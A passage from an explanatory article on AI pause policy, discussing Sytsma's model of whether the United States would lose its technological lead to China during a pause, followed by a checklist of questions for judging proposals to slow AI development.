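These shares depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma sampled uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5 for the rate at which a technological lead reinforces itself, so the lead was self-reinforcing from the outset in about 62% of the runs. Someone who thinks such reinforcement is unlikely would expect convergence much more often.

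The model gives reason to worry about a short loss of the lead if AI speeds up its own development. But the leader in Sytsma's model starts with all three of the advantages in technology, use and hardware. If China overtook a paused United States, it would probably still have far fewer chips. In Gan's earlier example of a 36-month pause, the leader temporarily lost first place but still finished first because of its extra compute. A pause would be more likely to cause a lasting loss of the lead if American companies also stopped building data centres.

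Catching up late would be difficult if AI improved itself. Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leading economy's research and hardware, imposed once that economy was five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases where the technological lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6% of cases where it was. A country that plans to pause and resume if China threatens to pull ahead therefore has to act before a large economic gap appears.

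Sytsma's model leaves out misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so it can help estimate the harm from losing the lead but cannot be used to compare that harm with a catastrophe. Sytsma also does not claim that the advantage would be strictly permanent, since a large outside shock could end it.

### Checking a published recommendation

Anyone reading a proposal to slow down, or an argument against one, can ask:

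1. Does the risk estimate include the rival's programme? The AI Futures Project's example spreads the 40% risk over three companies and gives no separate share to Chinese developers.
2. Does the policy slow the leader early, or does it hold the leader back at the most dangerous stage while the rival closes in?
3. Does the danger end when one country finishes? If the author doesn't know, the proposal should give the result for both cases.
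4. Does the permitted delay come from the rival's catch-up time or only from its lag, and does the recommendation survive if that time is half as long?
5. What happens if the rival doubles its research compute or merges its laboratories?
6. What will the leader do with the freed compute, and will the rival be able to use the resulting safety research?
7. What evidence would make the leader restart, and would it arrive early enough?
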